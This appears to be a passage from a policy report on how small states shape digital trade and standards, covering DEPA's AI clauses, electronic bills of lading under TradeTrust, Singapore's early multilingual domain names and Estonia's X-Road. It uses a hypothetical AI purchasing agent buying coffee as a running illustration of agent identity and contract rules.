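The data-flow article has firm wording, but an annex states that the article creates no rights or obligations under DEPA. Disputes over the AI article can go to arbitration, but that article requires very little. Members "shall endeavour to promote the adoption of ethical and governance frameworks" for trusted, safe and responsible AI, and endeavour to take account of internationally recognised principles such as transparency and fairness.

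If New Zealand complained that Chile had done nothing about AI for five years, Chile would probably need to show only that it had made some real effort, and publishing a voluntary guide might be enough. Singapore had published such a guide in 2019, so the article required nothing new of it. If New Zealand won and Chile still did nothing, New Zealand could suspend benefits of equivalent effect. But DEPA cuts no tariffs on ordinary goods, so there is little to suspend, and any member can leave with six months' notice.

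The article on digital identities is just as weak. It suggests common technical standards or recognition of each other's legal rules, and lets a member depart from it for a legitimate public policy reason. It covers identities that are "individual or corporate", which would include the café chain but might not include its purchasing agent. Under the article on payments, members should try to let banks verify people and businesses across borders through digital identities, but the article does not mention software that acts for them.

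The clause on electronic invoicing is much better. Members must design their e-invoicing measures to support cross-border interoperability and base them on international standards where these exist. A government would have trouble defending a purely national invoice format. Negotiators could write nearly the same clause for AI agents, but it would have little effect until a recognised body adopted a standard.

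They would also have to decide whether the industry's protocols count as open standards. DEPA defines an open standard as one that is available to the public and is developed or approved and maintained through a collaborative, consensus-driven process. MCP is public, but two Anthropic employees can veto any change to it, so lawyers could disagree about whether it meets the definition.

### Members, applicants and evidence of use

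The Digital Economy Partnership Agreement (DEPA) took effect in January 2021, and South Korea became its fourth member in 2024 (Kazinform, *South Korea officially joins global digital economy agreement*). Costa Rica joined in September 2026 at a meeting in Auckland (Murillo, 2026, *País se incorpora al Acuerdo de Asociación de Economía Digital*). The Singapore ministry's overview, *Digital Economy Partnership Agreement (DEPA)*, lists eight applicants: Canada, China, El Salvador, Peru, Thailand, Ukraine, the United Arab Emirates and Uruguay. The members have added a protocol to the agreement's 2020 text.

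Joining the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement (DEPA) takes time. According to The Korea Times' *Peru set to take part in DEPA* (2026), Peru and the members had agreed on its entry by January, but it was still on the list of applicants in September. China applied in 2021, and its chief negotiator was still meeting the members' negotiators on 8 September 2026 (Yicai, 2026, *商务部国际司司长陈超出席中国加入《数字经济伙伴关系协定》工作组首席谈判代表视频会议*).

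The members decide on applications by consensus, so Costa Rica, with about five million people, can now block China's entry. Small states almost never have such power over a large one in standards bodies. Small members can use it to insist that applicants accept the existing text, which the four founders of the 2005 agreement failed to do with the United States.

In November, Costa Rica told the 12 CPTPP members that it would not sign its accession, according to La Nación's *Esta es la carta con la que Costa Rica comunicó decisión*. This decision suggests why countries find DEPA attractive. The CPTPP opens markets for goods, which usually provokes opposition from domestic producers. DEPA doesn't open those markets, so a government can join it with little political difficulty. A long list of applicants is therefore good evidence that countries want to be associated with DEPA, but weaker evidence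 that DEPA changes what they do.

All three founders promised in the agreement to try to adopt the UN model law on electronic transferable records. By the end of 2024, more than four years after signing, only Singapore had done so.

AI clauses are spreading slowly. Global Issues' *Shaping AI Rules Through Trade Agreements* (2025) found that only 2.5 per cent of trade agreements mention AI. Of the 14 in the Asia-Pacific that did so in January 2025, nine had provisions specifically on AI. In February 2026 the Digital Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental group based in Riyadh, published its *Model Digital Economy Agreement with Commentary* (2026), a template that drew on a survey of national rules on subjects including AI and electronic transactions. Crediting DEPA with any of this would require finding its wording in agreements that none of its founders signed.

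### Singapore's later agreements and ASEAN's

Singapore has since concluded digital agreements with Australia, Britain and South Korea. Their articles on AI resemble DEPA's, with promises to cooperate and to work towards governance frameworks. The Australian agreement goes further, with a separate article on standards and conformity assessment. In it, the two governments recognise that accepting each other's test results can help digital trade, but neither promises to accept any particular result.

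Singapore's agreements with Britain and South Korea are also tied to free trade agreements. The British one is an integral part of the two countries' free trade agreement, according to the text in Enterprise Singapore's *UKSFTA Digital Economy Agreement*, and the South Korean one amends an existing free trade agreement, according to the text from Singapore's Ministry of Trade and Industry. This could make them easier to enforce than DEPA, because a wronged party can threaten to suspend the tariff cuts in a free trade agreement, while DEPA has almost nothing comparable to suspend. But the threat is useful only when an article contains a firm duty, and the AI articles contain none.

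ASEAN signed its Digital Economy Framework Agreement in Manila on 14 November 2026, after three years of negotiation. It is ASEAN's first standalone, legally binding agreement on the digital economy and covers data flows, electronic payments, cybersecurity and AI (Ranosa-Joshi, 2026, *Asean's economic agenda gets big push as ministers seal concrete outcomes*). It also bans import duties on digital transmissions, according to Wired-Gov.

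The agreement is due to enter into force 180 days after signing, which would be 13 May 2027. A Philippine trade official told BusinessWorld that the Philippines would first have to ratify it.

The agreement as a whole is described as legally binding, but an AI article in a binding treaty can still require members only to make an effort, as DEPA's does. The announcements list AI among the subjects covered but do not specify any duties for members. ASEAN's existing guides on AI are voluntary, so even a modest duty to base national rules on a common text would be new.

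The agreement's flexibility may be more useful for agents than its wording on AI. Cepeda (2026) reports in *ASEAN states sign Digital Economy Framework Agreement* that countries that are ready can start a project and let others join later. Gan Kim Yong, Singapore's deputy prime minister, said the first projects could include payment systems, digital identities for businesses and electronic trade documents. A digital identity for the Vietnamese exporter would help the café chain's agent even if the agreement doesn't mention agents.

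Officials' economic hopes for the agreement warrant some caution. According to Ranosa-Joshi, policymakers expect it to help raise the region's digital economy to as much as US$2 trillion by 2030. Cepeda cites a projection of US$368 billion for 2026. If the two figures measure the same thing, the digital economy would have to grow by about 53 per cent a year to reach US$2 trillion in four years.

### Why a bill of lading can have only one holder

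Electronic trade documents are the most technical of the projects Gan named, and they solve a problem close to the one agents pose. A shipping company (the carrier) issues a bill of lading when it takes goods on board. The bill is a receipt and evidence of the contract of carriage. It can also be a document of title, which means that its lawful holder can claim the goods at the port.

The 500-kilogram coffee order is too small to illustrate this, so suppose the café chain buys a full 18-tonne container for S$300,000. The exporter wants to be sure of payment before it ships, and the café chain wants to be sure of the coffee before it pays. Their banks solve this with the bill. The café chain's bank promises to pay once it receives the bill and the other agreed documents. While the bank holds the bill, nobody else can collect the coffee, so the bill also serves as the bank's security for the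 payment.

All this depends on the bill having only one holder at a time. If the exporter could give the same bill to two banks, both might pay, but only one could get the coffee. Paper prevents this fairly well because a sheet can be in only one place. Carriers often issue three originals, but once they have delivered against one, the other two are void. A computer file, however, can be copied perfectly any number of times.

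The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted its Model Law on Electronic Transferable Records in 2017 to solve this problem. Where a statute requires someone to possess a paper document, the model law accepts exclusive control of an electronic record in its place. The method used must be reliable and must do four things:

1. Pick out one electronic record as the bill, so that copies of the file do not count.
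2. Make it possible to control that record from its creation until it has no further effect.
3. Protect its contents from unauthorised changes.
4. Establish that one person has exclusive control, and identify that person.

The model law does not prescribe a technology. A central register kept by a company can meet these conditions, and so can a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together. The law also bars courts from rejecting a record merely because it was issued abroad.

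### One bill through TradeTrust

TradeTrust is a framework with open-source software that IMDA developed for documents of this kind. IMDA does not hold the documents or run a central exchange. Shipping companies, banks and software firms build the framework into their own systems. The bill for the 18 tonnes of coffee would travel like this:

1. The carrier loads the container in Vietnam and writes the bill as a structured file. It then creates a token on a blockchain and links it to this file through the file's hash. The token's record names the exporter as its owner and holder.
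2. The exporter sends the file to the café chain's bank and transfers the token. The bank's software checks that the file matches its hash, that the token is valid and that the bank now controls it.
3. The software also checks who issued the bill. The carrier has published the address of its token registry in a DNS record under its own domain name, so a forger could not make a token appear to come from that domain.
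4. The bank pays the exporter S$300,000. When the café chain repays the bank, the bank transfers the token to the café chain.
5. The café chain returns the token to the carrier, which cancels it and releases the container. Nobody can transfer the bill after that.

The exporter may still have a copy of the file, but only the person who controls the token can claim the coffee.

TradeTrust records the owner and the holder separately. One bank can therefore let another hold the bill while it checks the documents, without making that bank the owner. To change the owner, the current owner nominates a new one and the holder confirms the nomination.

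As with agents, the DNS record does not prove that a real company is behind the domain. A token also cannot show that the container holds coffee rather than sand. Anyone who steals the private key that controls the token can transfer the bill, much as a thief could with a paper one.

Early trials showed that the technology works. In 2021 the Australian and Singapore border authorities reported a successful trial in which traders and officials used TradeTrust to check certificates of origin. Those certificates do not confer title, so the trial tested authenticity but not transfer. Later that year, banks in Singapore and Abu Dhabi completed a trade-finance pilot with transferable records. Both trials involved willing partners and few documents, and neither could show how a court would settle two creditors' claims to the same token after a buyer goes bankrupt.

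### Changes in the law and the slow move from paper

Small jurisdictions were the first to adopt the model law, starting with Bahrain in 2018. Singapore followed in 2021 by amending its Electronic Transactions Act, and Abu Dhabi's financial centre, Belize, Kiribati and Paraguay adopted it the same year. Papua New Guinea adopted it in 2022.

Britain's change mattered more to shipping than all of these together. Parties to a bill of lading can choose which law governs it, and they usually choose English law, which by a widely quoted industry estimate governs about 80 per cent of bills. English courts had held that nobody can possess something intangible, so an electronic bill could not be a document of title. Companies worked around this with private platforms whose users all signed the same rulebook, but the rulebook did not bind a bank or buyer that had never signed it.

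Since September 2023, the Electronic Trade Documents Act has given electronic bills under English law the same effect as paper ones. It requires a reliable system that lets only one person (or a group acting together) control the document at a time and ends their control when the document is transferred. France passed a similar law in 2024.

Singapore probably helped show that the model law could work, but a larger influence on this reform would be hard to prove. Singapore and Britain signed their digital agreement in 2022, while Britain was preparing the reform, and Singapore's officials had been pressing for the model law. But England's Law Commission had already published proposals in 2021, and Britain had its own good commercial reasons to keep English law attractive to shippers.

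Most carriers and traders still use paper bills of lading. The Digital Container Shipping Association, whose members are large container lines, estimated that 1.2 per cent of bills were electronic in 2021, and the share had risen to only about 5 per cent by 2024. In 2023 nine of these lines promised to issue half their bills electronically within five years and all of them by 2030. If they keep that promise, these companies will have done more to spread electronic bills than any small government could.

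The share is low partly because everyone who handles an electronic bill has to accept it. Suppose a bill passes through a carrier, an exporter, a bank and a buyer, and each has an independent 50 per cent chance of being able to use an electronic one. All four could do so in only about 6 per cent of shipments. Even if each party's chance rose to 80 per cent, the figure would be only about 41 per cent. Legal reform removes one good reason to refuse electronic bills, but every party, including the buyer's bank, still needs the software to handle them.

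### What a clause on AI agents would need

DEPA's AI article does not require any government to accept anything, so it would not help the café chain's agent buy coffee. A useful clause would have to oblige members to recognise an agent's identity, its test results and the contracts it makes. Parts of such a clause already exist, and the part on contracts is the most developed.

The UN's 2005 convention on electronic communications in international contracts covers contracts that two automated systems make with each other. A court may not refuse to enforce such a contract merely because no person reviewed what the systems did. Singapore has joined the convention and put this rule into its own law. DEPA requires each member to maintain a law consistent with the principles of either the convention or a 1996 UNCITRAL model law. This duty is binding, and another member can take a breach to arbitration.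 However, a member could comply by choosing the model law, which is less helpful for contracts between two machines. It treats a message from a system that a company programmed to run automatically as the company's own, but it has no separate article on such contracts.

Even when the law recognises a contract made by an agent, courts must still decide what happens if the agent makes a mistake. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal considered trades that programs had made in cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price after a fault at the exchange. The exchange cancelled the trades, which the court held it had no right to do. To decide whether one side had knowingly taken advantage of a mistake, the court looked at what the programmer knew and intended when writing the program. This test suits programs that follow fixed rules but is poorly suited to a purchasing agent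 built on a language model, because the people who trained the model had no view about the prices of the goods it buys.

UNCITRAL's Model Law on Automated Contracting, adopted in 2024, comes closer to what agents need. Unless the parties agree otherwise, an automated system's action counts as that of the person who uses the system for that purpose. Under an optional article, the other party may not rely on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or ought to have known, that the user did not expect it.

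Suppose the café chain's agent orders 5,000 kilograms of coffee by mistake. If the café chain has bought 500 kilograms every month for two years, the exporter ought to suspect an error and might not be able to enforce the order. If this is the first order, the exporter has no reason to suspect one, and the café chain would probably bear the loss. It would also help the café chain if the exporter had seen a signed spending limit of S$9,000, because an order for S$86,000 would plainly exceed it. A trade agreement could require its members to adopt these rules, but if it only asked them to "endeavour" to do so, experience with transferable records suggests that many would take years.

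Trade agreements need a stronger obligation on digital identity than the one in DEPA. A clause could require each member to accept a credential confirmed by another member's company register as proof of which company an agent acts for. UNCITRAL published a model law on the cross-border recognition of digital identities in 2022. It covers people and companies, not AI agents, but that may be enough, since the exporter mainly needs to know which company stands behind the agent. The clause would also have to say who is liable when a register confirms a fraudulent company, because governments will be reluctant to accept foreign credentials otherwise.

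Recognition of test results is common for products but is the least developed part for agents. Under many agreements on telecommunications equipment, one government designates testing laboratories and the other accepts their reports. DEPA mentions mutual recognition only as one form that cooperation may take, and asks members to endeavour to recognise each other's data protection trustmarks. A clause on agents could work like the equipment agreements, with an annex that lists the approved testers and the tests they may perform. Members would need a quick way to update the annex, because every member has to complete its own legal procedures to amend DEPA, and by then the tests might be out of date. The treaty could instead allow a joint committee to change the annex.

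The CPTPP could also include such a clause. Ciuriak (2025) argues in *Updating the CPTPP Digital Economy Measures* that its electronic commerce chapter was advanced for its time but has fallen behind developments in AI. The CPTPP covers far more trade than DEPA and includes Vietnam, which is neither a member of DEPA nor an applicant. But all 12 CPTPP members would have to agree on the text, and they include Japan, Britain and Canada, which might well prefer their own wording. For the coffee order, the ASEAN agreement may be quicker, because Singapore and Vietnam could start by recognising each other's business identities without waiting for the other nine members.

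## Domain names in non-Latin scripts

An older Singapore project tried to change how domain names worked across the internet. In 1998, a team led by Tan Tin Wee, a biochemist at the National University of Singapore (NUS), built a working system for domain names in Chinese, Tamil and other scripts. The IETF adopted a different design as an internet standard in 2003, and nobody from Singapore was an author of its main document. Domain names written entirely in non-Latin scripts became available only in 2010.

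### Letters, digits and hyphens

In practice, the Domain Name System (DNS) carried names made up of the 26 letters of the English alphabet, ten digits and the hyphen. By the late 1990s web pages could be written in Japanese, but their addresses were still limited to these characters. In *Multilingual Domain Names*, a briefing for the UN's telecommunication agency, Hotta (2001) notes that Japanese may have over 100 ways to write his first name, all of which become "hirofumi" in a domain name. The problem also mattered to Singapore, where Malay, Chinese, Tamil and English are all official languages. According to APNIC's *Singapore's father of IDNs* (2022), Tan's research unit had already struggled to put official web pages into all four.

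Others had proposed solutions before Tan. In 1996 Michael Dillon suggested spelling out foreign characters with the permitted ones, but his scheme could handle at most 1,610 characters, far too few for Chinese. That December, Martin Dürst of the University of Zurich proposed a better scheme in *Internationalization of Domain Names* (Dürst, 1996). He wanted to answer the common objection that "it cannot be done". His scheme used Unicode, the standard that gives a number to every character in the world's main scripts. The user's software would turn each number into letters and digits, then add a hidden ending such as ".i" to mark the name as converted. The DNS servers would not have to change.

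The conversion, later called UTF-5, is simple enough to do by hand. *UTF-5, a transformation format of Unicode and ISO 10646* (Seng, Dürst and Tan, 1999) uses the example 日本語 (*nihongo*, the Japanese language). Its three characters have the Unicode numbers 65E5, 672C and 8A9E in base 16. The first digit of each number becomes a letter from G, for 0, to V, for 15. So 6 becomes M, 8 becomes O, and the whole name becomes M5E5M72COA9E. Base 16 uses no letter after F, so a letter from G to V always marks the start of a character.

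### The system that NUS built

Tan told a 2010 forum in Hong Kong that he had found Dürst's idea while looking for a way to make such names work. According to the transcript from APrIGF (2010), his programmers then built it as a proxy, a server that sits between the user and the ordinary DNS. JPNIC's *Do Domain Name Servers Dream of Kanji?*, a report by the Japanese registry that tested the system, describes how it worked:

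1. The user types 日本語 into a browser, which sends the name in whatever encoding the computer happens to use.
2. A modified name server works out which encoding that is. Japanese computers alone used several.
3. The server converts the name to Unicode and then to UTF-5.
4. It looks up the result in the DNS and sends the address back to the browser.

Users did not need new software, but the names worked only if their internet provider ran the modified server. Working out the encoding was also risky, because the same bytes can represent different characters in different encodings, and a domain name is too short to contain many clues.

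The first tests ran from March to July 1998 between NUS and people in countries such as Korea and Japan, using tens of names. In August the team demonstrated the system in Singapore to delegates discussing who should run the internet's names and numbers. Registries in China, Japan, Korea and elsewhere in Asia then joined a larger trial with hundreds and later thousands of names. The participants disagree about when this trial began. Subbiah (2006), in *IDN Global Deployment*, says October 1998, while Seng (2009), in *History of IDN*, says February 1999. Whichever date is right, Singapore had shown that domain names in non-Latin scripts could work across several countries before the IETF took up the subject.

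Hotta calls the NUS project one of the earliest efforts of its kind, but Tan contributed to that briefing, so it is not independent evidence. The IETF's own records are better evidence. James Seng, who had joined the Singapore project in 1998, and Marc Blanchet, a Canadian engineer, chaired the IETF's first session on the subject in November 1999. The agenda, *Internationalized Domain Name System BOF (idns)* (1999), states that "the initial proposal is based on the iDNS project". iDNS was the name of the Singapore system.

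Dürst's drafts had been public for almost three years by then without leading to a working group, so the trial deserves much of the credit for getting the IETF to act in 1999. The IETF would probably have had to act within a few years anyway, because companies and governments were beginning to deploy their own systems.

### Why the browser does the conversion

The IETF working group started in January 2000 under the same two chairs. Its charter required that the new names not disturb the existing DNS and that any computer still be able to look up any name.

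Engineers had practical reasons to avoid changing servers. *Internationalized Domain Name (idn)* (Conrad 2000), the minutes of a March 2000 meeting in Adelaide, records one participant's estimate that 40 per cent of the DNS still ran on an old version of its most common server software. Others thought eight years was an optimistic estimate for a full upgrade. Hotta adds that if only some networks upgraded, the internet could break up into "islands". A Japanese address might work in an office in Tokyo but fail in a hotel in Hanoi. If the browser does the conversion, only people who want to use the new names have to upgrade, and they can use the same browser on other networks.

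These arguments applied only partly to the Singapore system, since its proxy left the rest of the DNS unchanged. They were much stronger against rival proposals to send Chinese or Arabic characters through the DNS itself. But the danger of islands applied to the Singapore system too, because a traveller whose hotel had no proxy could not open the address.

In July 2000 the group agreed to use Unicode and decided that no proposal relying on local encodings would meet its requirements (IETF 2000, minutes). This ruled out the most distinctive part of the Singapore design, the server that recognised each user's encoding. Seng reported that an informal poll at a later meeting in San Diego favoured conversion in the application for the time being and left the longer-term approach open.

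The result was *Internationalizing Domain Names in Applications*, or IDNA, which the IETF published in March 2003. Faltstrom, Hoffman and Costello (2003), in *Internationalizing Domain Names in Applications (IDNA)*, wrote the main text. Patrik Fältström worked for Cisco, Paul Hoffman for two industry consortiums and Adam Costello at the University of California, Berkeley. Under their design, a browser handles 日本語.jp as follows:

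1. It splits the name at the dot and leaves "jp" alone, because DNS can already carry it.
2. It tidies up the other part, so that different ways of typing the same name give the same result. It turns capitals into small letters, for example, and wide Japanese versions of Latin letters into ordinary ones. The name 日本語 stays as it is.
3. It converts 日本語 to wgv71a119e with a method called Punycode. Punycode copies any ordinary letters first. It then records the gaps between the other characters' Unicode numbers, along with each character's position in the name.
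4. It adds the prefix "xn--" and looks up xn--wgv71a119e.jp like any other name. The user can still see 日本語.jp on the screen.

Punycode saves space because characters from one script have numbers close together, so the gaps between those numbers are small. Singapore's name in Tamil would take 33 characters in UTF-5, but takes 22 under the IETF standard, including the prefix. Space matters because each part of a domain name can have at most 63 characters.

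| | Dürst's draft, 1996 | Singapore system, 1998 | IETF standard, 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the conversion happens | User's software | Proxy or modified name server | User's software |
| Method | UTF-5 | UTF-5 | Punycode |
| Mark of a converted name | Hidden ending | Hidden ending | Prefix "xn--" |
| Working system | No | Yes | Yes |

By the test of influence used for the other cases, the NUS project probably affected when the IETF began its work, but there is little sign that it changed the text of the standard. Tan argued in 2010 that the standard was fundamentally the same as the system his team had running in 1998. Both turn Unicode into characters the DNS already accepts, but Dürst had published that idea first, as Tan acknowledged. The standard is also closer to Dürst's draft than to the Singapore system in where the conversion happens.

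Seng's role as co-chair may even have reduced Singapore's influence on the design. He gave up editing the requirements document because of it, and in September 2000 he wrote to the group's mailing list that it had kept him out of the design work he preferred.

### The company and the patents

By then Seng was also chief technology officer of i-DNS.net, a company NUS had set up in late 1999 to sell domain names in non-Latin scripts, and this second role caused trouble. The company began sales in Taiwan in December 1999, more than three years before there was a standard. Tan said its investors put in US$4 million and then US$20 million, and lost nearly all of it.

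In September 2000 Seng told the working group that i-DNS.net had applied for a patent (Seng, 2000, *i-DNS.net Patent Filing*). Seng offered licences on "fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms" if the standard used the company's contribution. Such terms can include a fee. Seng said the patent was unrelated to the group's work because it concerned names that arrived in several local encodings.

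Bill Semich, who worked for the registry of the .nu domain, disagreed strongly. The application's twelfth claim covered converting a name to Unicode and then to a form the DNS could accept, which sounded exactly like what the group was designing. But that claim depended on the first, which required the software to detect the encoding, so Seng's narrower reading was probably right. The dispute was damaging nonetheless. An employee of Walid, an American rival, accused Seng of a conflict of interest. Seng replied that the patent was defensive, that he disliked software patents and that anybody who thought a co-chair had hidden power could have the job.

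Neither critic was neutral. IT World Canada later counted six companies that had notified the IETF of patent applications in the area, including i-DNS.net, Walid and .NU Domain. Walid's claim was the most serious, because the company received an American patent in January 2001 that seemed to cover much of the group's solution. According to *Patent flap slows multilingual domain name plan* (Webster, 2001), the IETF asked Walid to license the patent for free and would probably have abandoned the approach otherwise.

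Dürst's old draft, which was free and clearly dated, unexpectedly became useful in the dispute over Walid's patents. A patent should cover only something new, and Fältström (2000), in *Patent claims from Walid*, had already pointed out that the draft was the IETF's first real document on converting Unicode for an unchanged DNS. Roozbeh Pournader (2003), a developer who had followed the dispute, later recalled in *Yo* that the group considered the patents invalid largely because of Dürst's work. No court ruled in the group's favour, but the IETF went ahead with the standard.

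### Twelve years to a whole address

The 2003 standard specified how to convert non-Latin domain names to ASCII. It did not cover who could sell those names or which domain endings would exist, and Singapore controlled neither decision.

VeriSign, the American company that runs .com, opened its own trial in November 2000. Within months it had more than 700,000 registrations in Chinese, Japanese and Korean, according to InternetNews' *VeriSign Tops 700,000 Multilingual Domains*. These names still ended in Latin letters, as in 日本語.com. i-DNS.net sold names entirely in another script, but they worked only for people who had installed its software or whose internet provider had modified its servers. ICANN, the American non-profit that coordinates the internet's top-level domains, did not recommend modifying servers.

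The modified servers nevertheless reached many people. Subbiah, who chaired i-DNS.net, estimated in 2006 that about 115 million users could open names in other scripts through their providers, and about 70 million through their browsers. These are a seller's estimates, and they count many users twice. He counted nearly two million names sold, about 90 per cent of them Chinese, Japanese or Korean, but many owners of VeriSign's names had not renewed them. According to his list of launches, Singapore's own registry began offering Chinese and Tamil names under .sg only in July 2005, after Japan, China, Poland and Germany had launched theirs.

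Browser makers also had a great deal of power. Internet Explorer, then by far the most popular browser, needed an extra program to handle domain names in non-Latin scripts until version 7 came out in late 2006.

ICANN had to allow endings in non-Latin scripts before whole addresses could use those scripts. It tested such endings from October 2007, approved them for countries in October 2009, and put the first ones into use in May 2010. These were in Arabic script, for Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

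Tan blamed ICANN and politics for most of this "12 year delay". The records support him better for the seven years after 2003 than for the five before, when engineers disagreed about what would break. Tan's own account in 2022 gave more weight to sceptical engineers. ICANN also faced difficult questions. Chinese has traditional and simplified characters, for instance, and several governments have an interest in deciding when two spellings count as the same name. Fraud was another problem, because a thief can imitate a well-known address by using the Cyrillic letter а, which looks just like the Latin a.

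The IETF had to revise its 2003 standard during the same period. IETF Journal (2008) mentions new developments and "real or perceived defects" in it. A new group under Vint Cerf, one of the internet's founders, started in April 2008, and the IETF published the revision in August 2010. The revision kept Punycode and the prefix but changed the rules on which characters a name may contain. For example, the old rules turned the German letter ß into "ss", so two different spellings became the same name. The new rules treat them as separate names and no longer depend on one old version of Unicode.

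### What this means for trials of agent names

The Internet Hall of Fame (2012) included Tan among its first members, alongside Tim Berners-Lee and Cerf. A small state that runs a good early trial of names for AI agents could likewise get the world's engineers to work on the subject. If it also wants its own requirements in the standard, it should probably let somebody else chair the standards group so that its best engineers are free to write.

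IMDA could also ask Google and its other partners on agent names to disclose their patents and licence terms before a trial starts. Publishing a dated draft of the design would make it harder for anyone to patent the same idea later.

Any trial should make its names easy to change. VeriSign's first names used the prefix "bq--", and some people registered names with that prefix before the service opened, which blocked others from registering the matching Japanese or Chinese names. When the IETF group changed its preferred method, VeriSign had to convert the names it had already sold. Changing an agent's name could also mean updating contracts, payment mandates and other companies' approved lists. Making trial names expire after a year would limit these problems.

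The choice of partners matters even more. NUS had the support of Asian registries and internet providers, but it needed browser makers and ICANN. For agents, the closest equivalent to the browser makers is the companies whose software will look up the names. Google is one of these companies, so IMDA starts in a better position than Tan did. If Google's agents checked a Singapore company's registration number before sending it an order, that would help the idea more than thousands of trial names that only Singapore's own software could read.

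## Estonia's data exchange system

Estonian agencies and companies have used X-Road since 2001 to request data from one another over the internet. It is a trust framework, a set of rules and technical means that lets parties who do not know each other verify identity, authority and responsibility. Unlike the Singapore team's domain names, which could not work everywhere until browser makers and ICANN cooperated, X-Road can be installed by a country without asking anybody abroad. This largely explains why it has spread.

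After Estonia became independent in 1991, each ministry developed its own IT systems, so the state's data ended up in many separate databases. X-Road connects them and leaves the data where it is. According to GovInsider's *Estonia's X-Road*, it links over 450 organisations and supports more than 3,000 digital services.

### One request from a bank to a register

Suppose a coffee importer in Tallinn applies for a loan, and the bank has to find out who may sign for the company. The business register has the answer. Both the bank and the register must already have joined X-Road, obtained certificates and signed a contract for the use of this service. The Nordic Institute for Interoperability Solutions (NIIS) maintains the software, and NIIS's *Use Case Model for Member Communication* (2025) sets out what happens next:

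1. A bank employee enters the query in the bank's own software, which passes it to the bank's security server. This is a gateway between the bank and everyone else on X-Road.
2. The security server checks the software's registration and certificate. It finds the address of the register's security server in a signed list that it downloaded earlier.
3. The two security servers open an encrypted connection and check each other's certificates. The bank's server signs the request with the bank's key, logs the request and signature, and sends both.
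4. The register's server checks that the bank may use this particular service. It verifies the signature, logs the request and passes it to the register's database.
5. The database returns the names of the people who may sign. The register's server adds a hash of the bank's request to the reply, signs the reply, logs it and sends it back.
6. The bank's server checks the signature and compares the hash with the request it sent. It then logs the reply and gives it to the bank's software.

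An outside authority later time-stamps both servers' logs in batches, so its workload depends on the number of servers, not the number of messages. According to NIIS's *X-Road Architecture* (2025), a server stops forwarding messages if it has gone too long without a time stamp, because it would then be hard to prove when an exchange took place.

If somebody later disputes the loan, the bank can produce the register's signed and time-stamped reply, which is tied to the exact question the bank asked. The register has its own copy. The reply proves what the register answered, but not that the answer was right, since the register may have been out of date.

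Nobody can use a service on X-Road until the member that published it names the organisations allowed access. X-Road checks only the organisation, so a bank, for example, has to make sure that its employee has a good reason to look somebody up.

Estonians can use a data tracker to see which agencies have viewed their records. Liisa Pakosta, the justice and digital affairs minister, said it had helped uncover several cases of misuse and a cyberattack. Daily Baltic's *Estonia moves to expand data tracker to 300 databases* (2026) reports that agencies join voluntarily and that the tracker covers 22 databases. A bill before parliament would extend it to about 300, including police databases.

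### What is central and what is distributed

| Central operator | Each member |
|---|---|
| Lists the members and their security servers | Keeps its own data |
| Approves the issuers of certificates and time stamps | Decides who may use its services |
| Sets rules, such as how recent a certificate check must be | Keeps its own message logs |
| Can block a member or a server | Checks its own staff |

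Messages travel directly between members, so the operator does not see the importer's details. NIIS's *X-Road Security Architecture* (2025) explains that security servers keep working for a time if the central server fails, because each has a copy of the central list.

This partly addresses Infoblox's warning that a central registry would be a single point of failure. A registry of AI agents could also let its users keep signed copies that stay valid for, say, a day, so they could keep trading during an afternoon's outage. During the outage, however, a server might keep accepting an agent that the operator had just tried to block.

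### How other countries came to use it

Finland, which has four times as many people as Estonia, chose X-Road for its own national system. According to NIIS's *New version of X-Road published by the Nordic Institute for Interoperability Solutions*, the two countries developed the software together from 2015 and handed it to the institute in June 2018. Wikipedia's article *X-Road* dates the institute's founding to 2017 and the open-source release of X-Road's central components to 3 October 2016. The licence lets anyone use and change the code.

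Iceland became a partner in NIIS in 2021 and uses X-Road as its government's data exchange platform, according to the European Commission (2023). It has two seats on the NIIS board (Ísland.is, *Iceland attends NIIS meeting in Tallin*, 2025). These seats give a country of about 400,000 people far more say over X-Road than any small country has over MCP or A2A.

According to the Danish Agency for Digital Government, Ukraine's Trembita system, which is based on X-Road, handled 17 billion exchanges in five years and now handles a billion a month. That is more than three times the monthly average over the five years. Trembita connects 196 resources and offers 1,179 web services.

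GovInsider counts over 20 countries that have adapted X-Road, including Cambodia, Brazil and Namibia, but this count does not separate national systems in daily use from small pilots. Agreements are even weaker evidence of use. NIIS announced a partnership with the German state of Schleswig-Holstein in February 2025, which shows interest but not that anyone there depends on X-Road.

By this report's test of influence, Estonia does well on adoption abroad. Without Estonia, Finland, Iceland and Ukraine would surely have built some way to exchange data other than X-Road. Network effects make a local protocol hopeless in a world market, but they didn't stop X-Road from spreading, because a government that installs it for its own agencies can connect them to nearly all the partners that matter to them, whatever its neighbours use.

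### The link between Estonia and Finland

Because of the same independence, two countries that use X-Road cannot automatically exchange data. Their operators first have to federate the two systems, each loading a file from the other into its central server. A bank in Tallinn could then query a Finnish register through the security server it already uses, if the register allowed it.

Estonia and Finland had connected their systems by 7 February 2018. OECD's *X-Road Trust Federation for Cross-border Data Exchange* describes the link as the first of its kind between countries. The number of monthly cross-border requests would be the best measure of the link's value, but published figures are hard to find, and the billions of exchanges inside national systems don't measure the link's use.

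One of the best-known digital services between Estonia and Finland uses an EU health network instead. Since January 2019, it has allowed Finns to collect their prescriptions from Estonian pharmacies.

Federation is also slow to extend. According to NIIS, it requires legal and administrative agreements between the operators and between the organisations that exchange data. As with the agreements on Singapore's device label, two countries that are each linked to a third are not automatically linked to each other, so connecting 20 countries this way would take 190 links.

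### Why the European Union uses something else

The EU uses eDelivery to exchange data between its member states, and eDelivery relies on a messaging specification called AS4. When an authority in one country requests a diploma or a birth certificate from another through the EU's Once-Only Technical System, the request and the document travel over eDelivery. The European Commission built its version of AS4 on specifications from OASIS, an industry standards consortium.

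X-Road's obvious weakness as a candidate was that no standards body had adopted any of its protocols and no other open-source product implemented them, as NIIS (2023) acknowledged. The specifications were public, but they followed one product's needs and even included details such as its version numbers. In practice, a country that wanted to use the protocols had to run X-Road itself, whereas a country using AS4 can choose among several commercial and open-source products or write its own.

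Timing probably mattered too, since AS4 became an OASIS standard in January 2013, more than three years before Estonia made X-Road's code open source. It would also have been awkward to ask large member states, many with their own systems, to install software that a few small ones controlled. Drezner would stress the size of those states, while Büthe and Mattli would point out that Estonia had brought a working product but no standard.

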